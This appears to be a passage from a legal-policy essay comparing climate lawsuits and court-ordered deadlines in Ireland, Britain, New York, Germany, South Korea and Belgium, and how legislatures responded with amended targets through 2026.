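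The government published the first plan prepared under the new rules, the Climate Action Plan 2023, in December 2022, nearly two and a half years after the earlier plan was quashed. Friends of the Irish Environment challenged it too. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Friends of the Irish Environment v. Government of Ireland*, the organisation argued that the plan did not show how the listed actions would keep emissions within the 2021 to 2025 budget. The group wanted the government to quantify the expected reductions and add measures if they fell short.

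The High Court dismissed the challenge in February 2025. Echo Live's *High Court dismisses challenge to 2023 climate action plan* reports that Mr Justice Humphreys found "considerably more detail" in the new plan than in the one the Supreme Court had quashed. According to Decisis' *State's Climate Action Plan 2023 Upheld Despite Concerns Over Emissions Reductions*, he also found that it had quantifiable measures and enough detail for a reasonable person to assess whether it would work, so it passed the 2020 test.

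The remaining claim was that the plan was inconsistent with the budget, and the campaigners lacked proof of this. They relied on reports by the Environmental Protection Agency and the Advisory Council, which had both highlighted the plan's inadequacy, but the judge wanted expert evidence as well. The council's criticism had carried significant weight in 2020, when the question was whether an ordinary reader could follow the plan. Judges can answer that by reading a plan, but they cannot tell just from reading it whether several hundred actions add up to a given number of tonnes.

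In *Friends of the Irish Environment -v- The Minister for the Environment* (Butler, 2026), the Court of Appeal dismissed the group's appeal on 19 March. According to the Irish case digest Decisis, the court found that the state's duties are exacting but don't require it to prove the effect of every measure with scientific certainty, and that the group had not engaged enough with the technical material. Newer plans had already replaced the 2023 one, so the dispute was technically moot. The judges heard it anyway because a new plan comes out every year, and otherwise no challenge would finish in time.

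On 1 July 2026 the Supreme Court gave the group permission to appeal again. Irish Legal News' *Climate Action Plan challenge reaches Supreme Court*, which draws on a statement from the claimants' side, reports that the group wants the court to clarify how far the government must quantify, justify or explain the measures in its plan, and what the duty to "ensure" consistency with the carbon budgets requires. If the judges read that duty strictly, a court could quash a plan because its figures do not show that it meets the budgets, which would go well beyond the 2020 ruling.

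The more detailed plans have not brought Ireland near its target. The same report cites official projections that current policies could cut emissions by up to 25 per cent by 2030, about half the cut the Act aims for. The climate minister has acknowledged that the country will miss the target.

### Britain: the same duty enforced twice

The United Kingdom's Climate Change Act 2008 also provides for carbon budgets. The government must prepare policies that will enable it to meet them, and must report those policies to Parliament. Campaign groups have twice relied on these duties to defeat the government in court.

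In July 2022 Mr Justice Holgate ruled that the minister had approved the Net Zero Strategy without knowing how much each policy was expected to contribute. Without those figures, the minister could not properly judge whether the policies together would meet the carbon budgets. Unlike the Irish judges, Holgate set a deadline, ordering the government to lay a lawful report before Parliament by 31 March 2023. The new minister laid the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan that day, according to the High Court's judgment in *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Energy Security* (2024).

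The replacement plan had more numbers, but in May 2024 the court found it unlawful too. The minister had assumed that every policy would deliver its full emissions savings, and had not received enough information about the risk that particular policies would fall short. The government had until May 2025 to write another plan, later extended to October. A newly elected government published this third version, the Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan, that month.

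The British rulings concerned what the minister knew, whereas the Irish ruling concerned what a member of the public could learn. The British approach comes closer to testing whether a plan will work, because a minister who must see each policy's risks will find it harder to sign off a plan that depends on everything going well. The court still did not say which policies to adopt, and a minister who has read the warnings and decides, with reasons, that the plan is good enough is in a much stronger position, even if the plan later fails.

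The deadline helped produce documents, but its effect on emissions is much harder to see. More than three years passed between the first ruling and the third plan.

### New York: the legislature changes the duty

The breach in New York was simpler because the state had not issued the required regulations at all. Its Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of 2019 called for emissions 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030 and 85 per cent below by 2050. The Department of Environmental Conservation had to issue regulations to meet these targets by 1 January 2024. It missed the deadline, and Citizen Action of New York and other groups sued in March 2025. Earthjustice's *NY Supreme Court Rules the State Must Issue Climate Regulations* notes that the department conceded it had not issued them.

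The department argued that the regulations had become infeasible because meeting the targets would cost consumers too much. On 24 October 2025 a trial court in Albany rejected this argument because the statute gave the department no discretion to choose not to comply. The judge ordered it to issue the regulations by 6 February 2026.

The judge chose that date with the legislature in mind. Its next session began in January, so the state would have a few weeks to get the law changed if it thought the targets were unaffordable. Barclay Damon's *NYS Department of Environmental Conservation Violated State's Climate Act* explains that the order applied unless the legislature altered the department's obligations first. This respects the separation of powers about as carefully as an order to act can, because the court enforced the existing law and left any change to the legislature.

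Governor Kathy Hochul took up the suggestion. In a statement quoted in Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Court Orders State Agency to Issue Regulations Implementing Climate Act*, she objected that the decision "fails to factor in the realities of today", including inflation and a hostile federal government. She said the state would consider both appealing the decision and changing the Act.

The department filed a notice of appeal on 25 November, which automatically suspended the order under New York law. It also asked the trial judge for more time, arguing that the February deadline was impossible to meet. The Climate Litigation Database's *Citizen Action of New York v. New York State Department* records that the judge refused in January 2026. An extension was pointless while the order was suspended, and the judge thought the department's real objection was to having any hard deadline. The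 6 February deadline passed with no regulations and no penalty.

On 26 May 2026 Hochul signed a budget law that amended the climate act. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Amends Climate Act and SEQRA* describes the amendments as a result of the court order. The main changes were these:

| | Act of 2019 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations due | 1 January 2024 | 31 December 2028 |
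| Interim target | 40% cut by 2030 | 60% cut by 2040, as far as feasible and cost-effective |
| Target for 2050 | 85% cut | 85% cut |
| Period over which gases are compared | 20 years | 100 years |
| Out-of-state emissions from extracting and transporting imported fossil fuels | Counted | Not counted |

The comparison period matters because methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down within a couple of decades. A tonne of it warms the planet about as much as 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but only about as much as 30 tonnes over 100 years. Switching from 20 years to 100 therefore cut New York's methane emissions by more than half on paper. New York's politicians changed the method themselves, whereas statisticians made the revision that eased the Dutch target.

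Both sides then agreed that the case was moot, and on 23 July 2026 the appeal court allowed the department to withdraw its appeal. The claimants had won on the law, but the regulations were due almost five years later than the Act had originally required, and there was no longer a 2030 target.

The department was already ignoring its deadline, so the lawsuit is not solely to blame for this. The claimants lost a target that existed on paper but that the state was making little effort to meet. The order forced the governor and the legislature to drop the target openly and answer to voters for doing so, which has some democratic value but does not reduce emissions.

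A legislative majority can repeal a duty set by ordinary statute, and Ireland may be about to do so in part. Section 15 of its climate act requires public bodies to act consistently with the latest climate plan as far as practicable. According to Irish Legal News, the government has drafted bills that would lift this duty for critical infrastructure, the passenger cap at Dublin Airport and an emergency gas reserve. A constitutional duty is harder to remove because amending a constitution usually takes a referendum or a much larger majority.

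## Germany 2021 and South Korea 2024: deadlines for the legislature

The German and South Korean constitutions both oblige the state to protect the environment, and each country has a constitutional court to which people can complain that a statute breaches their rights. In *Neubauer* (2021), the German court found that the national climate act did too little, and in *Do-Hyun Kim* (2024), the South Korean court reached a similar conclusion about its country's act. Both courts set a deadline for parliament to amend the law. The German parliament passed its amendment 18 months early, and the South Korean parliament passed its amendment almost six months late.

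### Keeping an unconstitutional law in force

Both courts used a deadline order, which keeps an unconstitutional provision in force until parliament amends it. The two climate acts protected people too little. Each had a target for 2030 but no adequate rules for the years after it, so striking down the provisions would have removed the only interim target in either act. Striking down a statute works well when it allows too much, for example by letting the police open letters without a warrant.

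The German court can require parliament to amend a law instead of declaring it void, according to a policy brief from the think tank Ecologic Institut. The Korean court can do this too, and Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, explains that such a decision preserves legal stability. The law that the claimants successfully challenged continues to apply, but they lose little by this when the alternative is no law at all. This kind of order requires an existing statute, which many countries lack for frontier AI. The order also goes to the legislature itself, whereas a civil court, like the Dutch one in the 2026 Bonaire case, addresses the state as a whole.

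The two countries treat a missed deadline differently. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) states that the German provisions "remain applicable" and sets no end date, so the 2030 target would have stayed in force if parliament had done nothing. The operative part also contains no penalty, so somebody would have had to go back to the judges, who have a general power to decide how to enforce their rulings. An earlier dispute about inheritance tax suggests how that might have gone. After parliament missed the 30 June 2016 deadline for amending the tax, the court announced that it would take the matter up again in late September, and the parties reached a compromise that month.

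In South Korea a provision normally lapses once the deadline has passed. In 2019 the Constitutional Court gave the National Assembly until the end of 2020 to amend the criminal law on abortion. The Assembly failed to do so, and the ban lapsed on 1 January 2021, which suited its challengers. But the climate claimants would have lost the 2030 target if the provision containing it had lapsed. A 2024 press report reposted on Daum, *Constitutional Court rules carbon neutrality act fails to protect rights*, said the climate provision would stay in effect "only until Feb. 28, 2026".

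The judges had foreseen the danger, and their decision, the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case No. 2020HunMa389* (2024), keeps the provision in force "until its amendment". They also wrote that nullifying the 2030 target after a missed deadline would contradict the purpose of the ruling. They put this in the reasoning and not in the order itself, so the target's legal status was somewhat unclear once the date had passed. Nobody seems to have treated the target as void, and in July 2026 Enerdata's *South Korea legally binds its climate targets for 2035-2045 period* (2026) still listed it as current.

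### Germany's missing rules for the 2030s

Germany's Climate Change Act of December 2019 required emissions to fall at least 55 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030, with yearly limits for each sector of the economy. It had no figures for later years, although Germany had committed itself to climate neutrality by 2050. Instead, the Act required the government to set further yearly limits in 2025 by ordinance, a regulation that ministers issue under a statute.

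The claimants included teenagers, residents of German islands, and people from Bangladesh and Nepal. Two environmental associations also filed complaints, but the court ruled them inadmissible because German law does not let an association bring a constitutional complaint on nature's behalf. The Irish Supreme Court had been similarly strict about standing eight months earlier. Excluding the associations did not change the outcome in Germany, because the individuals' complaints raised the same issues.

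The judges ruled unanimously and published their order on 29 April 2021. They found two provisions incompatible with fundamental rights: the second sentence of section 3(1), which contained the 55 per cent target, and the third sentence of section 4(1), which, together with Annex 2, set the yearly limits. They accepted the figures themselves and held the provisions unconstitutional only "insofar as they lack provisions on the updating of reduction targets" for the period from 2031.

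The court reasoned that the constitution requires Germany to become climate neutral, so the more the country emits before 2030, the less it can emit later, when the state might have to restrict almost everything people do. It held that fundamental rights already protect people against a law that pushes this burden into the future without preparing for it.

The plan for an ordinance in 2025 was not enough preparation, because the Act required the government to set new limits only once and did not say how far ahead they had to reach. The judges also doubted that 2025 was early enough for limits that would start in 2031. They gave transport as an example. If people learn early that the sector will be allowed only small emissions from a certain date, manufacturers can develop alternatives, and workers can take this into account when they choose a job or a place to live. The court cited the Irish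 judgment of 2020 as its main authority for requiring targets that reach far enough ahead. The Irish judges had wanted voters to be able to assess the government's plan, while the German judges were thinking of the people who would have to act on it.

The court also objected that the law left too much of the decision about the limits to the government. Parliament could let the government work out the yearly amounts, but it had to decide their size itself or lay down detailed criteria. A vote in the Bundestag, the lower house, to approve the government's ordinance was no substitute for a full legislative procedure, which takes place in public. Besselink had complained that the judges in *Urgenda* took a political decision away from government and parliament. *Neubauer* is much easier to reconcile with the separation of powers, because the judges moved a decision from the government to parliament.

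### The German target that survived

The claimants mainly wanted a stricter target for 2030, and they lost on this point. The constitution obliges the state to protect life and health from climate change, but it leaves the legislature a lot of room in how to do so. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), a strategy that did not aim for climate neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable, and simply letting the climate change and adapting to it would also be inadequate. Germany was aiming for climate neutrality and was not relying on adaptation alone.

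The harder question was whether 55 per cent was compatible with the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which states aim to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. The Act referred to this goal, and the judges treated it as parliament's own reading of what the constitution requires. Based on this goal, the German Advisory Council on the Environment, an official panel of experts, had calculated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 if the world was to have a 67 per cent chance of staying below 1.75°C. The emissions the Act allowed up to 2030 would use up nearly all of this, and the rest would barely last another year.

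The court accepted that the legislature had to take such estimates seriously. But nobody knew the size of the global budget precisely, and dividing it between countries involved value judgements, so the figure could not serve as "an exact numerical benchmark". The emissions allowed by the Act also did not quite exceed the budget.

The Dutch courts had faced similar uncertainty and still arrived at a number. They could point to years of conference resolutions that repeated the 25 to 40 per cent range, whereas the German estimate of 6.7 billion tonnes came from a national advisory body. The German judges concluded that parliament had to prepare for the possibility that the true budget was smaller than the estimate. A court can evidently require a state to plan for a danger without knowing how large it is.

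But if Germany was about to use up nearly its whole budget by 2030, a better timetable for the 2030s would not restore any of it. The order required parliament to prepare people for steep cuts without requiring the earlier cuts that would have made them less steep.

### A new German act within eight weeks

Parliament had until 31 December 2022. The environment ministry produced a draft on 12 May 2021, 13 days after the court published its order, and parliament passed the amendment on 24 June. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* gives the new figures:

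| | Act of 2019 | After the 2021 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Cut by 2030, from 1990 levels | 55% | 65% |
| Cut by 2040, from 1990 levels | No figure | 88% |
| Climate neutrality | 2050 | 2045 |

The amended Act also contains a target for each year from 2031 to 2040, the kind of guidance the court had found missing. The other two changes went beyond the order, since the judges had explicitly declined to fault the 55 per cent target and had not asked for climate neutrality before 2050.

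Political circumstances help explain why parliament did more than it had to. Several politicians, including the environment minister, welcomed the ruling as a way of building support for deeper cuts. A federal election was due in September, and the Greens were leading several polls when the order came out. The European Union had also agreed in December 2020 to raise its 2030 target from 40 to 55 per cent, so Germany would probably have had to tighten its national target anyway. The ruling gave the governing parties a reason to do this at once and allowed them to cite the court if anyone objected.

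Some of the claimants thought the new law still fell short of what climate science required. Other critics pointed out that the government had not shown how it would reach the higher targets.

### Germany loosens the Act in 2024

Until 2024, a ministry whose sector exceeded its yearly emissions limit had to present an emergency programme within three months. Transport and buildings repeatedly exceeded their limits, which embarrassed the ministers in charge. The governing coalition then changed the rules so that the government looks at total emissions from all sectors up to 2030, and low emissions from power stations can offset high emissions from transport. The government now has to take extra measures only if official projections show in two successive years that the total will be too high.

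The coalition kept the targets set in 2021, including those for the 2030s, so the gap that the court had identified did not reopen. Parliament did, however, weaken the yearly pressure to meet them. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever sector emits it. But people keep cars and boilers for many years, so delaying action in transport and heating makes the targets for the 2030s harder to meet.

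The 2021 order gave the judges no continuing role, so anyone who objected had to bring a new case. Greenpeace, the environmental group Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, including Luisa Neubauer, have done so. International IDEA reports that they argue German climate policy no longer complies with the ruling.

### South Korea: nineteen years without a figure

South Korea's carbon neutrality act of 2021 aimed for neutrality by 2050. Article 8(1) required the country to cut emissions by at least 35 per cent from 2018 levels by 2030, and the government set the exact figure at 40 per cent by presidential decree. The Act had no figures for 2031 to 2049. It only required the government to review its targets every five years and make each one stricter than the last.

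Members of a youth organisation had filed the first complaint in March 2020, against an earlier law. Three more complaints followed, one of which included a claimant not yet born. On 29 August 2024 the court ruled that Article 8(1) did not conform to the constitution. Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court* reports that the judges were unanimous on this.

The judges tested the Act against what Korean lawyers call the prohibition of insufficient protection. The state may choose how to protect people's rights, but it must take at least the minimum measures that are appropriate and effective. A review every five years did not meet this standard, because the Act did not specify how fast the targets had to tighten. A government that raised the target from 40 to 41 per cent would have complied. The judges expected governments to be tempted to do this little, since heavy industry is a large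 part of the Korean economy and the costs of cutting emissions come early.

They also had South Korea's record as evidence. The country has set emission targets since 2009, yet its emissions kept rising until 2018. In 2016 the government replaced its 2020 target with a 2030 target that was no stricter. It then let companies in the emissions trading system emit an additional 17.63 million tonnes in 2017.

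A second ground concerned the role of parliament, as in Germany. Climate targets restrict how people work and use their property, so the court held that the National Assembly had to set at least a rough path in the statute. The court also saw reason to review climate laws more strictly, because legislators who face regular elections tend to neglect long-term problems and the people most affected cannot vote yet. One claimant, aged 12, had told the judges that joining the lawsuit was the only thing she could do. The court's remedy nevertheless left it to the National Assembly to set the path.

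### Why the Korean court set no number

The claimants wanted the court to reject the 2030 target as well. They argued that South Korea's fair share of the world's remaining emissions was much smaller than the target implied, and they offered two ways of calculating it:

| How to share out the global budget | Korean budget for 1.5°C runs out | Korean budget for 1.7°C runs out |
|---|---|---|
| By population | around 2025 | around 2028 |
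| By share of current emissions | around 2032 | around 2042 |

The table shows the court's difficulty, because even for the same temperature goal the answer shifts by seven or fourteen years depending on a choice that no treaty settles. The judges found no undisputed international method for dividing the effort, and no calculation by a Korean institution that was accepted widely enough for a court to adopt. They also thought that an exact percentage depends on economic and diplomatic judgements that the legislature and the government should make.

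The claimants pointed out that governments at the 2023 climate conference had recognised the need to cut global emissions by 43 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. The court replied that a global figure does not determine what any one country must do. The Dutch state had made much the same argument about the range for developed countries, but the Dutch Supreme Court had not accepted it as a defence.

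As a rough check, the Korean judges drew a straight line from the country's emissions in 2018 to zero in 2050. On that line, emissions in 2030 would be 37.5 per cent lower than in 2018. The target of a 40 per cent cut by 2030 was slightly stricter, so the judges could not say that it left too much of the reduction until after 2030. They made clear that passing this check did not make it the best target available.

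South Korea's Constitutional Court required emissions targets for the years after 2030 but did not specify them. The National Assembly could choose the intervals between targets. It could set a minimum and let the government fix the exact percentage by decree, as it had done for 2030, or limit total emissions over several years. The court chose the deadline of 28 February 2026 partly because the Assembly had needed about 14 months to pass the original act. It also considered when the country's next climate pledge under the Paris Agreement was due and how long it might take to reach broad agreement on the targets.

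### Missing the deadline

The National Assembly amended the climate act in October 2024 but left Article 8(1) unchanged, according to International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)*. In December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and his impeachment and the election of a successor took up the first half of 2025.

International IDEA partly attributes the Assembly's missed deadline to political instability and elections. These are unlikely to be the whole reason, because the new president took office in June 2025, nearly nine months before the deadline, and his Democratic Party already had a majority in the Assembly. The climate minister, Kim Sung-hwan, gave another explanation in June 2026. He told journalists that the parties had failed to agree before the session ended, and so had the ministries, as Kim Eun-jae (2026) reported in *김성환 기후장관 “탄소중립법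 개정, 가장 강력한 감축 목표치 제안돼야” [기웃, 기후]*.

South Korea's two main parties disagreed about how quickly to cut emissions. The conservative People Power Party wanted the same reduction every year until 2050. The Democratic Party preferred deeper cuts at the start, in line with the 1.5°C goal.

In early 2026, with the deadline close or already past, the Assembly put the question to a panel of about 300 randomly selected citizens. The panel recommended early cuts. Hankyoreh 21's *탄소감축 경로 법에 명시됐지만… 부담은 미래세대에* (2026) reports that 77.9 per cent of the panel's members chose this path, as did 75 per cent of a separate group representing future generations. The court had wanted to allow time for this kind of public agreement. International IDEA noted in April that the Assembly was aiming to pass the law in May, but the Assembly missed that date too.

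The climate ministry then considered a compromise in which the law would give a range for 2040 and 2045 instead of a single figure, making room for both paths (Kim Eun-jae (2026), *[단독] 기후부, 2040·2045년 감축목표 ‘범위형’ 검토…탄소중립법 절충안 되나*). On 1 July, opposition members of the Assembly's climate committee still warned that excessive targets would harm manufacturing and young people's jobs (Shin (2026), *기후특위 野 의원들 "경제계, 탄소중립 단기 감축 부담 핵심산업 직격탄 우려*). Three weeks later a subcommittee approved a bill with ranges.

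By then the Assembly's leaders were treating the missed deadline as a problem in itself. On 28 July the Speaker promised to speed up the final vote in order to cure the law's constitutional defect, Financial News' *Law to Cut Greenhouse Gas Emissions by 69% to 80% by 2040* (2026) reports. The Assembly also had a task force for repairing statutes that the court had found unconstitutional. Its first result, on 20 August, was an amendment on payments to bereaved families, according to Seoul Shinmun's *국가유공자법 개정안 본회의 통과…‘위헌법률 TF’ 첫 성과* (2026).

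The Assembly passed the climate amendment on 26 August 2026. Financial News' *Housing Supply Bill Delayed by Party Workshops* (2026) lists it among 35 uncontentious bills passed that day, while a disputed housing package was delayed. The ranges had evidently reduced disagreement over the amendment.

### What the Korean ranges require

The government promulgated the amended Act on 8 September 2026. International IDEA takes these targets from Article 8(4) to (6) of the new text:

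| Year | Lower limit of the cut, from 2018 levels | Upper limit of the cut, from 2018 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 53% | 61% |
| 2040 | 69% | 80% |
| 2045 | 84% | 90% |

The government chooses a figure within each range by presidential decree. The lower limits follow the straight line the court had used as its check. Cutting emissions from their 2018 level to zero by 2050 in equal yearly steps means cutting 3.125 percentage points a year, which comes to 53 per cent by 2035, 69 by 2040 and 84 by 2045. The upper limits follow the path for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

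The new percentages are not directly comparable with the old 40 per cent. The old target compared South Korea's gross emissions in 2018, 727.6 million tonnes, with net emissions in 2030, which subtract what forests and technology remove from the air. This made the cut look larger than it was. The new targets start from net emissions in 2018, which is a fairer baseline.

Climate groups objected mainly to a rule in the amended Act that bases emissions trading and similar regulations on the lower limit of the ranges. Bizhankook's *Controversy Over ‘Effectiveness’ of Carbon Neutrality Act Amendment* (2026) quotes Choi Chang-min of the climate group Plan 1.5, who calls the upper limit a "floating number" because no regulation depends on it. Bae Bo-ram of the campaign group Solutions for Our Climate expects the national plan to follow the lower limit too, and doubts that local governments will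 choose to aim higher. She also fears that such wide ranges will make it harder to plan the electricity system, including when to close coal plants.

If emissions fall in a straight line between the target years, a country at the lower limits emits about 40 per cent more between 2035 and 2050 than a country at the upper limits. The difference is slightly more than one year of emissions at the 2018 level. The trading system covered 73.5 per cent of South Korea's emissions when the court ruled in 2024, so the lower limit will apply to most of the economy.

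Hankyoreh 21 reports criticism that the law therefore fails to reflect the purpose of the ruling and still leaves the heavier burden to future generations. The coalition Climate Crisis Emergency Action called the upper limit a deception. Plan 1.5 added that only 19.9 per cent of the citizens' panel had supported the straight line.

The critics have a strong political case, because the Assembly asked the public and then gave legal force mainly to the answer that most of the panel had rejected. Their legal case is weaker, because the court had objected to the absence of figures and left their level to the legislature. It had also accepted a 2030 target only a little above the straight line. But it wrote that the state must set the most ambitious target and keep raising it so that later burdens do not grow, and a future claimant could quote that sentence.

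Besides the ranges, the amendment requires the government to write a reduction roadmap every five years, according to *정부, 5년마다 탄소감축 로드맵 의무화* (Choi, 2026). The government must consider the IPCC's findings and the effects on vulnerable groups when it sets targets, and a national institute will estimate how much the country can still emit. That estimate may matter in court. In 2024 the judges had no widely accepted domestic calculation to rely on, and an official one would fill part of that gap.

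### What each order contributed

The two parliaments had similar amounts of time, about 20 months after the order's publication in Germany and 18 in South Korea. The German parliament needed only eight weeks because the governing parties already wanted, or at least were ready to accept, stricter targets before an election. In South Korea the parties disagreed about the substance, and they faced no penalty for missing the deadline because the court had removed the most serious consequence, the loss of the 2030 target. That was sensible, since letting the target lapse would have punished the claimants for the Assembly's delay.

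Without the court's order, the German government would have set yearly emission limits for the 2030s by ordinance in 2025. Because of the order, parliament set them four years earlier in a statute, which it can change only by a public vote. The order also gave politicians an occasion to raise the 2030 target, but the EU had a new target too, so it is hard to know how much of the increase was due to the court.

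The Korean government had already announced the 2035 range in its December 2025 pledge under the Paris Agreement, and the Assembly copied it into the Act. Under the usual five-year cycle, the 2040 target would have followed in about 2030 and the 2045 target in about 2035, so the order produced them roughly four and nine years early. International IDEA also sees the court's influence in the upper end of the ranges, which has less legal force than the lower end.

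Neither order determined how ambitious the new law would be. The German judges ordered rules for the 2030s, and parliament also tightened the target for 2030. In South Korea, where the judges ordered figures, parliament adopted ranges whose lower ends follow a straight line. A deadline order can make a legislature fill a gap in the law, but the majority in parliament decides how. Koreans who think the new targets are too weak can complain to the Constitutional Court again, though the first complaint took nearly four and a half years to decide.

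## Belgium, 2023: a reduction order with penalties held in reserve

On 17 June 2021 the Brussels Court of First Instance ruled that all four governments responsible for Belgium's climate policy were doing too little, but refused to order any cut in emissions. On 30 November 2023 the Brussels Court of Appeal ordered three of them to bring Belgium's emissions at least 55 per cent below the 1990 level by 2030. It postponed deciding whether to impose a penalty payment until it had newer emissions figures.

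The case began in June 2015, when the non-profit organisation Klimaatzaak ("climate case" in Dutch) and 8,422 people sued the federal state and the regions of Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels. Another 50,164 people joined later. The first court rejected an attempt to add 82 trees as claimants because Belgian law gives trees no legal personality. *Climate litigation, separation of powers and federalism à la belge* (Slautsky, 2024) recounts that the parties also argued about whether to hold the case in French or Dutch. The Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest court for civil cases, decided on French in 2018.

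### One breach, two answers

Both courts found a breach of Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention and of the general duty of care in the Belgian Civil Code. The first court ordered no emissions cuts because, in its view, the size and pace of Belgium's cuts, and the way its governments shared them out, "are and will be the result of a political decision", with which judges cannot interfere.

The appeal judges reasoned that governments could choose how ambitious to be above a certain minimum but could not lawfully do less, so a court that ordered only the minimum did not remove any lawful choice. Below that level, the judges wrote, "there is no longer any need to arbitrate with other interests", such as economic growth. On this view, the separation of powers limits how large a cut a court may order, whereas the first court had thought it barred courts from setting any figure. The appeal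 judges also cited Belgium's persistent failure to act and the need to protect individual rights effectively.

The judges presented the order as a repair for damage. Freshfields' *Belgium's 'climate case'* (2023) lists the damage they recognised, including anxiety about the climate and a lost chance to avoid some of the warming. Belgian courts normally prefer to repair damage directly where possible, and the judges awarded no money. Belgian lawyers disagree about whether a court can use this rule to prevent future harm.

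The evidence had also changed a little. The European Union adopted its climate law 13 days after the first judgment, with an EU-wide target of a 55 per cent cut in emissions. The appeal judges could therefore cite a figure in binding legislation, although EU leaders had already agreed on it in December 2020.

The claimants raised their demands as the case went on:

| Stage | Main demand for 2030 | Minimum demand for 2030 | What the court ordered |
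|---|---|---|---|
| Summons, 2015 | 55% | 40% | |
| Final submissions to the first court | 65% | 55% | No figure |
| Appeal | 81% | 61% | 55% |

The first court had refused the 55 per cent reduction that the appeal court later ordered. On appeal, the claimants argued unsuccessfully for a higher figure, but they got what they had originally asked for in 2015.

### How the judges reached 55 per cent

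The judges first assessed the years 2013 to 2020. They held that Belgium should have aimed to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent by 2020, the figure in the Dutch order, and should have raised that target to 30 per cent by 2018 at the latest. They presumed a breach where both the target and the results were inadequate. A government could rebut this presumption by showing that stronger measures would have been a disproportionate burden, but none of the three did.

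For 2030, the claimants relied on a March 2023 study by the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj, who used the IPCC's estimate of the remaining global carbon budget to calculate Belgium's share. That share depends mainly on two choices.

One question is how to divide the global emissions budget between countries. Suppose two countries have equal populations, one emits three times as much as the other, and they have 40 tonnes left between them. An equal share per person gives each country 20 tonnes. A method called grandfathering divides the budget in proportion to existing emissions, so the heavier polluter gets 30 tonnes and the other gets 10. Grandfathering therefore favours a rich industrial country like Belgium.

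The other choice is how much risk to accept. The IPCC put the remaining budget at 400 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5°C, and at 500 billion for an even chance.

| How to divide the budget | Chance of staying within 1.5°C | Cut for Belgium by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally per person, allowing for past emissions | Two in three | 81% |
| Grandfathering | Two in three | 61% |
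| Grandfathering | One in two | 55% (the court's figure) |

The claimants presented 61 per cent as the absolute minimum because it already used grandfathering, the sharing method most favourable to Belgium. Verfassungsblog's *The Belgian Climate Case* (2023) explains that the judges accepted grandfathering but not the two-in-three chance. Scientists had not agreed on those odds, and the IPCC's reports also considered an even chance.

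A rough calculation shows how much the odds matter. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If emissions had fallen in a straight line to zero from 2020, a budget of 400 billion tonnes would have lasted until 2040, and one of 500 billion until 2045. A country keeping to the global pace would have had to cut its 2020 emissions by 50 per cent by 2030 under the smaller budget, or 40 per cent under the larger. Belgium's emissions were already about a quarter below their 1990 level in 2020, so by 2030 they would have had to be roughly 62 or 55 per cent below it.

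The arithmetic alone does not make 55 per cent a minimum, however. The IPCC also publishes a larger budget for a one-in-three chance, which would have led to a smaller cut. The judges needed a reason to use the budget for an even chance, and they had one in existing political commitments. The EU had written 55 per cent into law, and Schoukens (2023), in *Waarom het klimaatarrest een juridische mijlpaal vormt in de Belgische rechtspraak*, notes that the Belgian federal government had put the same figure in its 2020 coalition agreement. Slautsky observes that the court does not always make clear whether it is relying on a scientific or a political consensus. The political consensus seems to have mattered more for the 55 per cent figure.

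The German constitutional court in 2021 and the South Korean court in 2024 did not derive a number because national carbon budgets were too uncertain. The Belgian judges derived one despite this uncertainty by choosing the option more lenient to the defendant at each step. That makes it hard for a government to complain that the court was too strict. But grandfathering rewards countries for having polluted heavily, and the judges acknowledged that this might be unfair to the rest of the world. They thought the separation of powers prevented them from ordering what they considered fair, so they left it to politicians to do more.

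### Why Wallonia was cleared

The first court had found all four governments in breach. On appeal, Wallonia could show newer figures. In 2014 it had adopted a target of cutting emissions by 30 per cent by 2020, and by then they had fallen by 38.5 per cent. It had also put the 55 per cent target for 2030 into a draft decree, the regional equivalent of a statute. Flanders, by contrast, had followed the EU's 20 per cent target for 2020.

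The judges said they would disregard the artificial drop in emissions during the pandemic, but they do not seem to have made a similar allowance for industrial decline. Slautsky describes Wallonia as still recovering from the closure of its coal and steel industries, and those closures probably account for part of its success in cutting emissions. A court that judges a government by its emissions can easily credit it for reductions caused by economic decline, much as the Dutch state benefited from Covid-19 and cheap gas in 2020.

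Wallonia's record nevertheless helped the claimants. The other governments found it harder to call a 30 per cent cut unrealistic because a region under the same constitution had chosen that target and beaten it. Schoukens adds that Germany, Britain and Sweden had all aimed for more than 30 per cent by 2020.

### One target for several governments

Belgium's three regions have their own parliaments and are not subordinate to the federal government. They control much of environmental policy, planning and building regulation, and share responsibility for energy and transport with the federal government. None of the four governments can impose a climate plan on the others.

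They also have different interests. Flanders depends heavily on the port of Antwerp and its petrochemical plants, while Brussels is a city with little room for wind farms or heavy industry. The four governments have repeatedly struggled to agree, so Belgium has been late in sending the European Commission the climate plans that EU law requires.

Both courts rejected this excuse. The first held that the federal structure does not release any government from its obligations, and the appeal court found that the authorities had failed to cooperate loyally. The appeal court then ordered the federal state, Flanders and Brussels to take the measures needed, in consultation with Wallonia, for Belgium as a whole to cut its emissions by 55 per cent. The governments had to agree among themselves how much each would cut.

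Suppose Belgium emitted 100 units in 1990. The target allows 45 in 2030, but the country emits 50. Flanders might say that the federal government taxed fuel too lightly, and the federal government might blame Flemish building rules. The excess could also come from Wallonia, which the court's order does not cover. Verfassungsblog's *From Urgenda to Klimaatzaak* (2023) calls Wallonia's position ambiguous, because the region escaped condemnation but still has to cooperate with the other governments.

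With a joint target, the judges can avoid dividing the reduction among the governments, the most political part of the problem, for as long as the governments meet the target or agree on shares. If they do neither, the judges will have to work out each government's share before deciding which of them disobeyed. Slautsky warns that this would be another formidable task and would expose the judges to further accusations of meddling in politics.

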